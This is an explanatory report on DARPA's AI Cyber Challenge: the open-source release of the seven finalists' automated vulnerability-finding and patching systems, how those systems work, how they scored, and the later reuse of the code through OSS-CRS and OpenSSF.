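# The open-source release of the AI Cyber Challenge finalists' cyber reasoning systems

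## What was released, and on what terms

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition to build programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency that funds health research. On 8 August 2025, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, DARPA named the winners and put the source code of four of the seven finalist programs online for anyone to use. The other three followed within weeks. DARPA intended the code as a public resource for securing open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse. Much of the critical infrastructure in the United States, from power supply to hospitals, runs on such software.

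### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owners do not want, such as leak data or run the attacker's commands. Most begin as ordinary programming errors. Andrew Carney, who managed the programme for both agencies, borrowed a line about stage magic in his DEF CON ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, to say that a vulnerability is sometimes only a bug that somebody has spent an unreasonable amount of time on. A patch is a change to the source code that removes the vulnerability and leaves the software's intended functions intact.

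A proof of vulnerability (PoV) is an input that shows a suspected flaw is real by making the program crash or misbehave. It need not be a usable attack. A file that crashes an image viewer is a PoV, even if it does not by itself give anyone control of the computer.

Fuzzing is the standard way of finding such inputs. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. It usually cannot test a large program directly, so developers write harnesses, small programs that feed the generated inputs to one part of the software. Sherman, a fuzzing researcher, gives the example of a harness that starts a geometry library, reads two shapes from the fuzzer's raw bytes and has the library compute where they overlap. Sherman notes that much of today's code goes unfuzzed because no harness reaches it.

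A program that reads slightly past the end of a block of memory may keep running with no visible sign of the error. A sanitizer is instrumentation that developers add when they compile the software, and it reports such errors as they occur.

OSS-Fuzz is Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Each enrolled project supplies its harnesses and build instructions in a common format, which the AIxCC final adopted. So a project already in OSS-Fuzz is, in principle, in a format the released systems can analyse.

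A cyber reasoning system (CRS) takes in source code, looks for vulnerabilities, confirms them with PoVs, and writes and tests patches, all without human intervention. The idea predates large language models. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016 ran similar systems on purpose-built programs. AIxCC instead used real open-source software written in C and Java, and supplied the competitors with language models.

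### The competition

Forty-two teams entered. For the semifinal, at DEF CON in August 2024, the organisers put synthetic vulnerabilities into copies of five well-known projects (Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite and Apache Tika). The seven best teams each received $2 million (DARPA, 2024) and had a year to improve their systems.

The scored round of the final opened on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. The rules prohibited human interaction, and DARPA revoked the teams' access to their own cloud accounts as the round began. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the competition by researchers from several teams and from the organisers, counts 53 challenges, 48 of which carried points. Systems had to search a whole codebase in some challenges and find what a proposed code change had broken in others. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and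 $50,000 on language models during the round.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defined a vulnerability more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a flaw that enables a crash reachable through a harness. Mistakes that cause no crash, such as showing one patient's record to another, generally fell outside the contest. The released systems therefore come from a competition about one large class of security flaws, and a user should not expect them to cover the rest.

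Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million, Trail of Bits the second prize of $3 million and Theori the third prize of $1.5 million. These prizes, the semifinal awards and up to $7 million for small businesses at the start made up the $29.5 million set out in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024). According to DARPA's results announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team. Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, provided expertise.

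### The open-source condition

Under section 3.4 of the rules, a team that wanted to accept a semifinal or final prize, or to compete in the final, had to agree to release its systems "as open-source software under a license approved by the Open Source Initiative", a non-profit organisation that keeps the generally accepted list of open-source licences. This requirement covered both the semifinal and final versions of each system.

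The requirement to publish came with the $2 million semifinal award, so it applied to all seven finalists, not only the three that won money in the final. The public therefore received the weaker systems along with the strong ones, which is useful to anyone who wants to compare designs. Finalists had two weeks from the end of the final to publish their code, and DARPA reserved the right to release the code of any team that missed the deadline. A team that refused faced disqualification.

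The two exemptions covered intellectual property that a team already held before the competition's kickoff in March 2024 and outside commercial products on which a system relied. The second matters in practice because the systems depend on commercial language models, which are not part of the release. Zhang and colleagues found that about 94 per cent of the teams' spending on models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The teams mostly published the software around the models. This code prompts the models, runs the fuzzers and checks the answers. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* is therefore misleading when it describes the published systems as open-source models. Carney told reporters that maintainers of open-source projects could use all the toolsets for free, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest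 Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, but someone still has to pay for the model queries.

The June 2025 guide also required teams that trained their own models to publish the architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) under a licence that let others use and reproduce the model. These teams had to show their training data to the organisers but could keep it from the public. The requirements affected very little, since only one team deployed a model it had fine-tuned.

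DARPA let each team choose any licence that met the rule, and the guide gave the MIT License as an example. Each team had to put its licence in a file named LICENSE at the top of its repository. The MIT License lets anyone use, modify and sell the software provided the copyright notice stays in place, so a company could build the code into a closed commercial product. Some other approved licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish their changes. DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode of 22 September with accompanying text, confirms that all seven systems carry an approved licence but does not name the licences, so anyone planning to build on a system would need to check its LICENSE file. No approved licence may restrict what people use the software for, so the terms of the release are the same for defenders and attackers.

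### What appeared, and when

Carney's slides gave a timetable for the releases. The systems of Shellphish, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits came out on 8 August, along with SHERPA, a tool that generates harnesses. FuzzingBrain was to follow on 10 August, and BugBuster and Lacrosse on 24 August, two weeks after the convention closed. The competition's infrastructure, challenges, data and telemetry (the logs of what each system did) were due in October, "pending disclosure to maintainers".

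The first part went largely to plan. Four systems were available on 8 August, according to that day's announcement, and all seven were public by the podcast of 22 September. DARPA gave no publication dates for the last three, so it is unclear whether those teams met the deadline. Trail of Bits released more than the rules required. Its *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) announced the two competition versions and a standalone version that runs on an ordinary laptop, within a budget for model use that suits a single project.

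The October material came out in stages. In September, DARPA was already directing its podcast listeners to the archive for infrastructure and challenges. On 22 October Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, published *AIxCC curl details* (2025), which examines the flaws the organisers had planted in curl's code for the final. By November a third party had uploaded *OSS-Fuzz-AIxCC*, the competition's modified version of OSS-Fuzz, to the sharing platform Hugging Face. Its instructions show how to build a challenge project, compile the harnesses with a chosen sanitizer and replay an input that causes a crash.

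In August DARPA promised to release the data and telemetry "in the coming weeks". But in March 2026 its *Data Explorer*, the web page meant to offer them, still carried a "coming soon" notice, with the explanation that disclosures were not finished. Zhang and colleagues also describe the competition data as awaiting DARPA's official release.

Some delay is justified because the logs contain inputs that trigger real vulnerabilities, which the systems found during the final in addition to the planted ones. Publishing those inputs before the maintainers had fixed the flaws would give attackers a list of targets. Kudu Dynamics, which organised the competition for DARPA, reports each flaw privately to the software's maintainers, with help from two specialist security organisations. Details stay secret until a fix is out or 90 days have passed. A 90-day period that began in August 2025 would have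 ended that November, but Zhang and colleagues report that disclosure was still going on when they wrote in 2026. Their study relied on the complete database, which the organisers shared with them. Other researchers can read the systems' code, but they cannot yet check from official records how it behaved in the final.

DARPA's *Open Source Archive* collects the material on one website and links to the semifinal and final versions of every system. The table below lists its main contents. The remarks on how individual systems are built come from Zhang and colleagues, except the one on RoboDuck, which comes from Theori's description of its code.

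| Item | Who made it | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta (Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH) | Run or study the winning system |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits, a security company in New York | Run the competition system, or the separate laptop version |
| RoboDuck | Theori, a US and South Korean team | Study the complete code that ran in the final |
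| FuzzingBrain | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, an academic team | Reuse any of 23 strategies, each written as a standalone script |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish, an academic team | Study or reuse parts of a system with 53 components |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug, an academic team | Study a system that relies mainly on conventional fuzzing to find bugs |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse, an industry team | Study a system that runs several language models in parallel or as fallbacks |
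| SHERPA | AIxCC | Generate harnesses for code that handles input from possible attackers |
| Competition API | AIxCC organisers | Send challenges to a system and collect its answers, as in the final |
| Challenges | AIxCC organisers | Test any tool on real software with known, planted flaws |
| Finals scoring pipeline | AIxCC organisers | See how the organisers turned event logs into scores |
| Challenge Repository Visualizer | AIxCC organisers | Browse the challenge code and see how a system detects a flaw |
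| CRUMBS (Cyber Reasoning Unified Model Benchmark System) | AIxCC organisers | Nothing as of March 2026, when DARPA was still withholding the data |

SHERPA addresses a problem that the competition did not cover. The organisers supplied harnesses for every scored challenge, but much real software has none. The scoring pipeline takes the competition's event logs as input. As long as DARPA withholds the logs from the final, outsiders can inspect the scoring method but cannot recompute the result.

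### DARPA's case for the release

Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, said in the August announcement that current methods of finding and patching flaws are slow and expensive and depend on a limited workforce, while adversaries use AI to amplify their attacks. On the podcast, he called the software beneath modern services "ancient digital scaffolding" and said repairing it was "beyond human scale". Carney added that volunteers write much of this software and donations fund it.

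People in that position cannot easily buy new security tools, so the open-source condition matters to them. Nextgov's *DARPA prepares to assess top teams in DEF CON AI-cyber competition* (2025) reported that, before the final, Carney described the aim as helping the owners and operators of critical infrastructure without forcing extra costs on them. In 2024, DARPA had justified the condition as a way to get the technology to security specialists and software developers sooner. Its guide to the final also listed commercial hopes, including to "seed the next generation of software companies", which a licence that permits resale would help.

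ARPA-H was concerned about hospitals. Jennifer Roberts, director of the agency's Resilient Systems Office, said on the podcast that a third of US hospitals are at risk of bankruptcy, so one cyberattack could determine whether a hospital stays open. She also said that off-the-shelf security tools are not enough for the wide variety of medical devices that must work around the clock.

Others saw promise in the plan. In *Hacking for Defenders* (2024), Google committed to building advances from the competition into OSS-Fuzz, which would bring them to many projects without any action by the maintainers. David Wheeler, who worked for OpenSSF and was supporting the competition, was more guarded. In *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, a message to a security mailing list, he called the approach promising but welcomed the tools only if they proved "good enough".

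When the competition ended, Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office responsible for it, said that people could simply download the systems and start patching their software. DARPA and ARPA-H still set aside a further $1.4 million for the finalists to bring their technology into real software that matters to critical infrastructure. Winchell said the agencies would pay each team in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000, as it put its system to work there. Teams could not earn this money just by publishing their code.

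## How the released systems work, and how well they performed

All seven systems follow roughly the same steps because the competition specified their inputs and outputs. They differ mainly in how much they rely on language models to find vulnerabilities and in how they repair them.

### From source code to report

A system receives a project's source code, along with the OSS-Fuzz files needed to build it and run its harnesses. In a full scan, any flaw in the codebase counts. A delta scan comes with a proposed change, and only flaws that the change introduces or exposes count. DARPA gave the example of a change that turns on a setting, making an old flaw in previously disabled code reachable.

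After compiling the project, most systems search for flaws in two ways at once. Fuzzers start from sample inputs called seeds, alter them at random and keep those that reach new parts of the code. Language models read the code, pick out suspicious places and write short Python scripts that produce inputs meant to trigger the suspected flaws. Five teams passed the resulting inputs to their fuzzers, including those that failed. lkmidas (2025), a member of the BugBuster team, explains in *Two-year Recap* that a model's input may be only a byte or two away from causing a crash, and a fuzzer can find the remaining change.

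Atlantis then runs each crashing input again, because a PoV has to work reliably. In a delta scan, it also checks that the input does not crash the code as it was before the change, according to the team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

Large-scale fuzzing can produce hundreds of crashing inputs for a single flaw. Most systems merge these duplicates by comparing stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program crashed.

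To write a patch, a language model receives the crash report, looks up the relevant code and drafts a change. The system applies the change, rebuilds the project and reruns the PoV. All the systems except BugBuster also run the project's own tests. If a step fails, the system returns the error to the model, which tries again. Several systems then use the finished patches to look for more duplicates, because two crashes stopped by the same patch probably have the same cause.

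The final output is a report that links the PoV to its patch. It may also include a verdict on an alert from a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it and often raises false alarms. The organisers sent out 13 such alerts, five of them false, to test whether the systems could tell true alerts from false ones.

DARPA checked patches more strictly than the systems did. The organisers rebuilt the software, ran the functional tests, and tried each patch against their own PoVs and those of all seven teams. People then reviewed the patches, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong.

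### What language models add to fuzzing

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing alone on the final's challenges, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each harness. Over three runs, fuzzing triggered 34 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where programs often expect complex, structured input and many of the flaws cause hangs or exhaust memory.

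Every system except Lacrosse found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing missed, 22 different ones in all. Zhang and colleagues credit mainly the language models, because few teams made other improvements to their fuzzers. The evidence is indirect, since the study did not rerun the systems with the models removed, but the missed flaws do have features that suit a model:

- **Structured inputs.** Some flaws appear only when the program receives a valid spreadsheet or a PDF with an embedded form. Random changes usually break such a file, whereas a model can work out the format from the source code and write a script that produces valid ones.
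- **Logical constraints.** Other flaws lie behind a condition, such as a text pattern, a compressed block of data or an arithmetic check. A fuzzer gets little sign that it is getting closer to meeting the condition, but a model can read it and construct an input to match.
- **Code changes.** Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in delta scans, where the proposed change shows a model where to look. Atlantis and BugBuster also had conventional fuzzers that steer towards chosen code, but these two systems found no delta-scan flaws that the others missed.

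The models did worse when an input needed a long chain of exact calculations. No system triggered a flaw in curl that sat behind AES encryption and Base64 encoding.

### The seven designs

The table summarises the designs as Zhang and colleagues describe them.

| System | How it finds flaws | How it repairs them |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Many methods side by side: several fuzzers, language-model agents and tools that solve for the input a branch requires | Eight different patching agents |
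| Buttercup | Ordinary fuzzing, with mid-priced models writing seeds and PoVs | Four agents in sequence: find the cause, plan, write, review failures |
| RoboDuck | Agents filter a long list of suspected flaws, then write PoVs | One agent patches and questions another about the code; can patch without a PoV |
| FuzzingBrain | Models write PoVs directly, with basic fuzzing in parallel | 23 separate strategies in one simple design; can patch without a PoV |
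| Artiphishell | 53 components, including models that write grammars for fuzzers | Two kinds of patcher, then five minutes of fuzzing on the patched program |
| BugBuster | Conventional fuzzing, with models writing seeds | One agent run with 16 combinations of settings |
| Lacrosse | Conventional fuzzing; several models vote on suspected flaws | One workflow that moves from cheaper to dearer models; can patch without a PoV |

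RoboDuck relies most on agents. Its static analyser and models first list many suspected vulnerabilities, nearly all of them false. A cheap model then gives a yes-or-no answer on each, and the system uses the probability of that answer to shorten the list. A more thorough agent examines the rest. According to lkmidas's account of an interview with the team, about half of those that pass this last stage are real. The BugBuster team had not expected such a design to work, and lkmidas conceded that the team was "proven very wrong".

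The teams also differed on whether to submit patches for flaws they could not trigger. Such a patch can fix a flaw that is easy to see but hard to reach, but the team has no proof that the flaw is real. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews held before the code was released, reported that Theori would submit up to two such patches for every patch with a PoV. Team Atlanta had switched the option off.

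### One example: five flaws in one function

The final included shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy of about 19,000 lines of C. The organisers planted five buffer overflows in `json_parse_ex`, the function that reads JSON data. A buffer overflow is an access beyond the end of a block of memory.

One of the flaws affected how the parser read the word `true`. When the parser reads a `t`, it should check that at least four characters remain, but the planted version checked for only three. If the input ended with `tru`, the check passed and the parser read one byte past the end. The checks for `false` and `null` had the same mistake.

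Finding a proof of vulnerability (PoV) for this challenge is fairly easy. The system builds the project with a sanitizer, and the fuzzer tries inputs until one ends in the wrong place. The sanitizer then reports an overflow in `json_parse_ex`. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers meant the challenge to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

All five crashes occur in the same function and differ only by line number. Systems that grouped crashes by function, or by how similar the reports looked, therefore treated separate flaws as duplicates and discarded valid PoVs.

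Patching partly made up for this. Atlantis had triggered only the flaw in `true`, but its patch corrected the length checks for all three words. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), an account of Atlantis's patching component, shows the patch. Three of the seven systems patched shadowsocks flaws for which they had no PoV. Two of those three cannot start a patch without a PoV; they had begun from a flaw they could trigger and also corrected the same mistake elsewhere in the function.

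Kim and colleagues conclude that deciding when two vulnerabilities are the same is very subjective. A developer might well call several similar vulnerabilities one mistake made several times. The final's totals depend on how the organisers counted.

### The results of the final

The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects and contained 63 synthetic vulnerabilities. Systems had six hours for a delta scan and twelve for a full scan, and might have to handle eight challenges at once.

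Together, the seven systems found 54 of the synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43. Early reports gave these results as 77 and 61 per cent, because Carney's award slides put the total at 70. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the rates to 86 and 68 per cent. The old figures still appear, for instance, on a page by the ACTION AI Institute, whose work contributed to Artiphishell.

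The corrected announcement also wrongly says that teams patched 68 per cent "of the vulnerabilities identified". They patched 43, which is 68 per cent of all 63 vulnerabilities but 80 per cent of the 54 that the systems found.

In the 2024 semifinal, the systems had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. Better technology explains only part of the rise. According to lkmidas, the semifinal budgets were hundreds of times smaller, and the semifinal included the Linux kernel, which the final left out.

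DARPA also counted 18 real vulnerabilities, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the full database, count 25 and 12.

The next table gives each system's results. The numbers of correct submissions are calculated from the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report, and exclude duplicates. They include both real and synthetic vulnerabilities. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of FuzzingBrain's 28 were real.

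| System | Score | Correct PoVs (of those submitted) | Correct patches (of those submitted) | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
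| BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

No single system came close to the combined total of 54 flaws, so any one of them used alone would probably find less than 86 per cent of the flaws in a similar test.

The scoring favoured repair. A PoV earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a correct report linking the two up to 7. Submissions lost value as the deadline approached, and a low share of correct submissions reduced a team's total for the challenge. These rules are why BugBuster came sixth even though it found nearly as many flaws as Atlantis.

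DARPA's best-known cost figure is about $152 per task. On Carney's slides, this is the cost of one success of any kind, which could be a PoV, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a linked report, but the ACTION AI Institute presents it as the average cost of finding and patching a vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,400 successes at $152 each, and many of these were presumably repeated PoVs for the same flaws. Spending per correct patch, which includes spending on searches that found nothing, is a better measure of cost. It was about $1,600 for RoboDuck, the cheapest of the larger systems, and $3,300 for Atlantis.

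### Why the scores differ so much

Atlantis scored nearly 80 per cent more than Buttercup. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability, the ability to keep running without human help, explains most of the gaps between teams. Atlantis kept scoring through all seven phases of the round, while Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring. The likely trigger was Wireshark, a network analyser whose 47 harnesses take up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered.

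The more stable systems had failures too. BugBuster lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission component. The team had put stability above new ideas all year, but lkmidas recalls that the team added the parts that select and submit patches shortly before the deadline, which made testing "a nightmare". Atlantis produced nothing on the challenges from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents. On systemd, a broken file link stopped Atlantis's patching component from starting, and three flaws went unpatched.

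Buttercup finished second, ahead of RoboDuck, because its submissions were more accurate. RoboDuck had more points before penalties, but it lost about 16 points for incorrect submissions and finished 8.7 points behind Buttercup.

The final ranking is therefore weak evidence about which design finds or repairs flaws best. To gauge how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues also tested two simple patching agents, MultiRetrieval (one of Atlantis's eight agents) and Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding tool). Given the organisers' PoVs, MultiRetrieval correctly fixed 31 of the 63 vulnerabilities and Claude Code fixed 33. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably combined ordinary fuzzing with such an agent would have finished in the top three.

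That estimate is plausible, but the laboratory conditions were favorable. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses known to reach a flaw, the agents did not have to find the flaws themselves, and a fix counted if any of three runs produced it. The tests used a model from February 2025, and Zhang and colleagues point to striking progress in early 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what simple agents can do now.

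The study's lead authors come from Georgia Tech, the winning team's institution, and a gift from Team Atlanta paid for part of the work. But organisers and members of two rival teams also took part, and the study uses the official scores. The finding about stability attributes Atlantis's win largely to dependable engineering, which is not especially flattering, and several rivals' accounts of their own failures support it.

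### How many patches were right

Experts who read the simple agents' patches found that many were semantically incorrect despite passing every automatic check. These made up 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38 per cent) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46 per cent).

Some of these patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, for example by limiting how many times an endless loop could repeat. Others changed what the program does. A patch for the image library libavif produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. In shadowsocks, an agent added a stray `break` statement that made part of the parser's code unreachable.

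The more accurate finalists did better than the agents. About 16 per cent of Atlantis's patches and 21 per cent of Buttercup's were incorrect. The comparison favours the finalists somewhat, because they patched mostly flaws they had managed to trigger and could hold back doubtful patches, while the agents attempted all 63 flaws. Still, the finalists fixed 16 flaws that both agents had failed to fix. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several PoVs, fuzz the patched program or have a model criticise the patch. Artiphishell submitted only 11 patches, all of them correct. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain were far less accurate, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges.

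These rates may be too optimistic for everyday use. Kim and colleagues reviewed Atlantis's patches from the final and found that 27 of 28 were correct for planted flaws, but only 4 of 14 were correct for flaws the organisers had not intended, which included real ones and accidental side effects of the planting. One of the incorrect patches caught the error at the top level and returned an empty result, leaving the fault in the parser. Kim and colleagues blame the lack of functional tests written for these flaws. A maintainer who runs such a system on real software will usually lack such tests too, and would need to read each patch before accepting it.

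## What happened to the code after its release

In March 2026, seven months after the first releases, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the published code of all seven finalists and found that the systems "remain largely unusable outside their original teams". Most of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, the home of Team Atlanta, and their paper introduces a framework meant to solve the problem, so they had a reason to stress it. But the code is public, so anyone can check the obstacles they describe.

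### Why the systems were hard to reuse

The final ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, in an environment that no longer exists, and much of the published code still depends on it. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines and about 46 terabytes of storage, and it requests more machines from Azure while running. Anyone who wants to use it on a different cloud or a single server first has to replace the code that depends on this setup.

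Each team had also built its own version of the same supporting software, such as the controls on model spending and the test environment that applies a patch and rebuilds the program. Five of the seven used the open-source package LiteLLM to send queries to model providers. This duplication makes the systems harder to maintain, though it doesn't stop anyone from running them. When a provider changes its interface, every team has to make the same repair. In Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community*, Andrew Chin, who leads the OSS-CRS project, also blamed a lack of long-term maintenance.

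Combining systems was even harder. A researcher who wanted to use Atlantis's fuzzers with Buttercup's patching agents would have had to rebuild one system's components inside the other. Chin and colleagues make this criticism of all seven systems, but it seems too harsh for FuzzingBrain, whose 23 strategies are separate scripts.

Someone who wanted to run one system as it stood had better options. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had standalone versions by March, and Shellphish had published a guide to installing Artiphishell locally. "Largely unusable" therefore fairly describes the competition versions but is too strong for the release as a whole.

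Cost was another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues point out that the finalists could spend hundreds of dollars on each challenge, whereas a small project needs a system that runs cheaply on one machine. Its maintainers would also have to arrange access to language models and decide how to fit machine-written patches into their normal review.

### How OSS-CRS works

OSS-CRS does not look for flaws itself. It runs other systems on an ordinary machine, inside containers (isolated packages that hold a program and everything it needs). The user supplies a project in the OSS-Fuzz format and one configuration file, then gives three commands:

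1. `prepare` builds the chosen systems' own tools. These do not depend on the project, so the user can keep them for later runs.
2. `build-target` compiles the project with whatever instrumentation each system needs.
3. `run` starts the systems, which work until they reach a time limit or the user stops them.

The configuration file assigns each system its processor cores, a memory limit and a dollar budget for model queries. These queries all pass through one gateway, which tracks each system's spending and rejects its queries once the budget runs out. Chin and colleagues warn that a system without such a limit can cost more than $1,000 an hour. The gateway also lets users switch providers, or use a model on their own hardware, without changing a system's code.

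Systems that run together exchange results as files. Each one saves its test inputs, PoVs and patches in its own folder, and a background service copies them to a folder that all the systems can read. One team's agent can then repair a flaw that another team's fuzzer found. If one system fails, the others keep running. In the March version, the service removed only exact copies of a file, so it would keep two different inputs that triggered the same flaw.

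For the first test, Chin and colleagues adapted three of Atlantis's bug-finding parts, taking between one and just over four working days for each. Some of the group had built Atlantis, so outsiders would probably need longer. The group left out a few components, including one that had produced only 1.7 per cent of Atlantis's results in the competition.

Chin and colleagues then ran Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, which ranged from 3,000 to nearly two million lines of code. Each run had 16 cores of a single 32-core machine, 24 hours and $50 for models. Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. When the paper came out, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one and not yet responded to the other six. At one run per project, the models cost at most $400, or $40 per bug, not counting the machine or the people who reviewed every patch. They did not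 report what an ordinary fuzzer would have found in the same projects, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to Atlantis's more advanced methods.

### The move to OpenSSF

In April 2026 OpenSSF accepted OSS-CRS as a sandbox project, its category for young projects. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reported that Team Atlanta had by then used the framework to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP and U-Boot, which starts many embedded devices. The 25 presumably include the ten from the first test.

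The foundation's Cyber Reasoning Systems Special Interest Group discusses the work every two weeks. By 20 April it had integrated the bug-finding parts of all the finalists' systems, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026). This removed much of the obstacle, at least for finding flaws, that Chin and colleagues had described a month earlier. But the group still listed real-world deployment as future work, and it still needed an Azure account to run the systems on remote servers as planned.

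Much of the later work was meant to make the framework easier to use. In May the group added a mode that clusters duplicate crashes and writes reports on them, and OpenSSF announced components for it taken from Atlantis and RoboDuck. Users could also run two tools based on Claude Code with an ordinary Claude subscription. In June the group discussed a proposal to generate harnesses automatically, since OSS-CRS cannot analyse a project that has none. The group was still developing the framework in late July, when it discussed changes for running systems offline.

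A presentation on 13 July was less encouraging. The presenter, who had looked for bugs both with OSS-CRS and with a simpler AI agent outside it, noted that security researchers often search many projects for one kind of bug. But OSS-CRS could not carry knowledge from one project to another, resume an interrupted search or choose its own targets.

### The final's real vulnerabilities

DARPA counted 18 real vulnerabilities, Zhang and colleagues counted 25 in ten projects, and the security company Ada Logics reproduced 27. All three counts cover the same competition, so they should not be added together. Of DARPA's 18, six were in C and twelve in Java. The software's maintainers had also found and fixed one of the C flaws. All 11 patches were for Java flaws, according to CyberScoop.

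OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) to handle disclosure, and OSTIF chose Ada Logics for the job. Woeste, who works for OSTIF, writes in *Hack to the Future* that Ada Logics confirmed each issue before reporting it. In several cases, maintainers received a system's patch along with the report.

Some of the 27 did not need to be reported as security problems. Projects had already changed the code behind some, and others fell outside what a project treats as a security flaw. Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect any type of exception (an error that interrupts a program) when it processes a document, so it does not count an input that causes one as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found another issue, which the project had not fixed. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 were left.

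Woeste thinks some fixes came early because the teams had given their harnesses to the projects before the checks were complete, and ordinary fuzzing with those harnesses then found the same bugs. If so, one of the competition's first practical benefits came from its harnesses, which need no language model to run.

### What the teams found afterwards

The $1.4 million integration programme ended in March 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported its results, and FuzzingBrain published its own count in February. The table also includes two totals from Woeste.

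| Work | Vulnerabilities found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Integration programme | 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis | DARPA paid $830,000 of the $1.4 million |
| FuzzingBrain's campaign | 62 in 26 projects | Maintainers confirmed 43 and fixed 36 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug, the BugBuster team | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 in other software | Woeste gives no number of fixes |
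| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | Maintainers fixed nine and confirmed eight more |

The rows probably overlap, because the teams could enter the same finds in the integration programme. There is no reliable total.

The $830,000 comes to exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. This is hard to reconcile with the $10,000-per-project limit that Cybersecurity Dive describes, unless several teams earned money for work on the same projects. About 40 per cent of the fund went unspent, even though the teams could propose their own targets.

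FuzzingBrain's campaign has the most detailed public record. The team used language models to help write harnesses, fuzzed each target for 20 hours or more, and checked that each crash came from the software and not from a faulty harness. It reports a false positive rate below 5 per cent. Maintainers of the printing system CUPS fixed all six reported issues, but maintainers of BlueZ, the Linux Bluetooth software, had fixed none of the five reported to them by February. The total of 62 is somewhat high, because two of the CUPS issues appear, from their names, to be in fuzzing code that ordinary users never run.

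In a later update, the team said that most of the 62 came from harnesses already in OSS-Fuzz. It has since focused on writing new harnesses for security-critical projects with little fuzzing.

### Use by people outside the teams

All four rows of the table describe work by the finalists. There is little public evidence that anyone else has used the released systems to find and fix flaws, though maintainers could be running one without announcing it. Several volunteers have contributed code to OSS-CRS, including a tool that checks whether a patch makes sense, but this is evidence of interest in the framework, not of results from it.

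The competition's ideas have spread more visibly through people than through the released code. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, joined Microsoft with several teammates and worked on MDASH, an AI system that finds vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. In the Microsoft interview *From research to reality*, Kim said that AIxCC had influenced everything the group did there, "even like at the idea level and lessons level". Theori has turned its own system into a commercial product, Xint. Both products suggest that the competition produced methods worth paying for, but neither shows that outsiders can use the open-source code.

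### What maintainers need

Open-source maintainers were already struggling with AI-generated reports. Stenberg ended curl's paid rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because too many were poor. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video toolkit, complained that Google had reported valid bugs to them without providing fixes.

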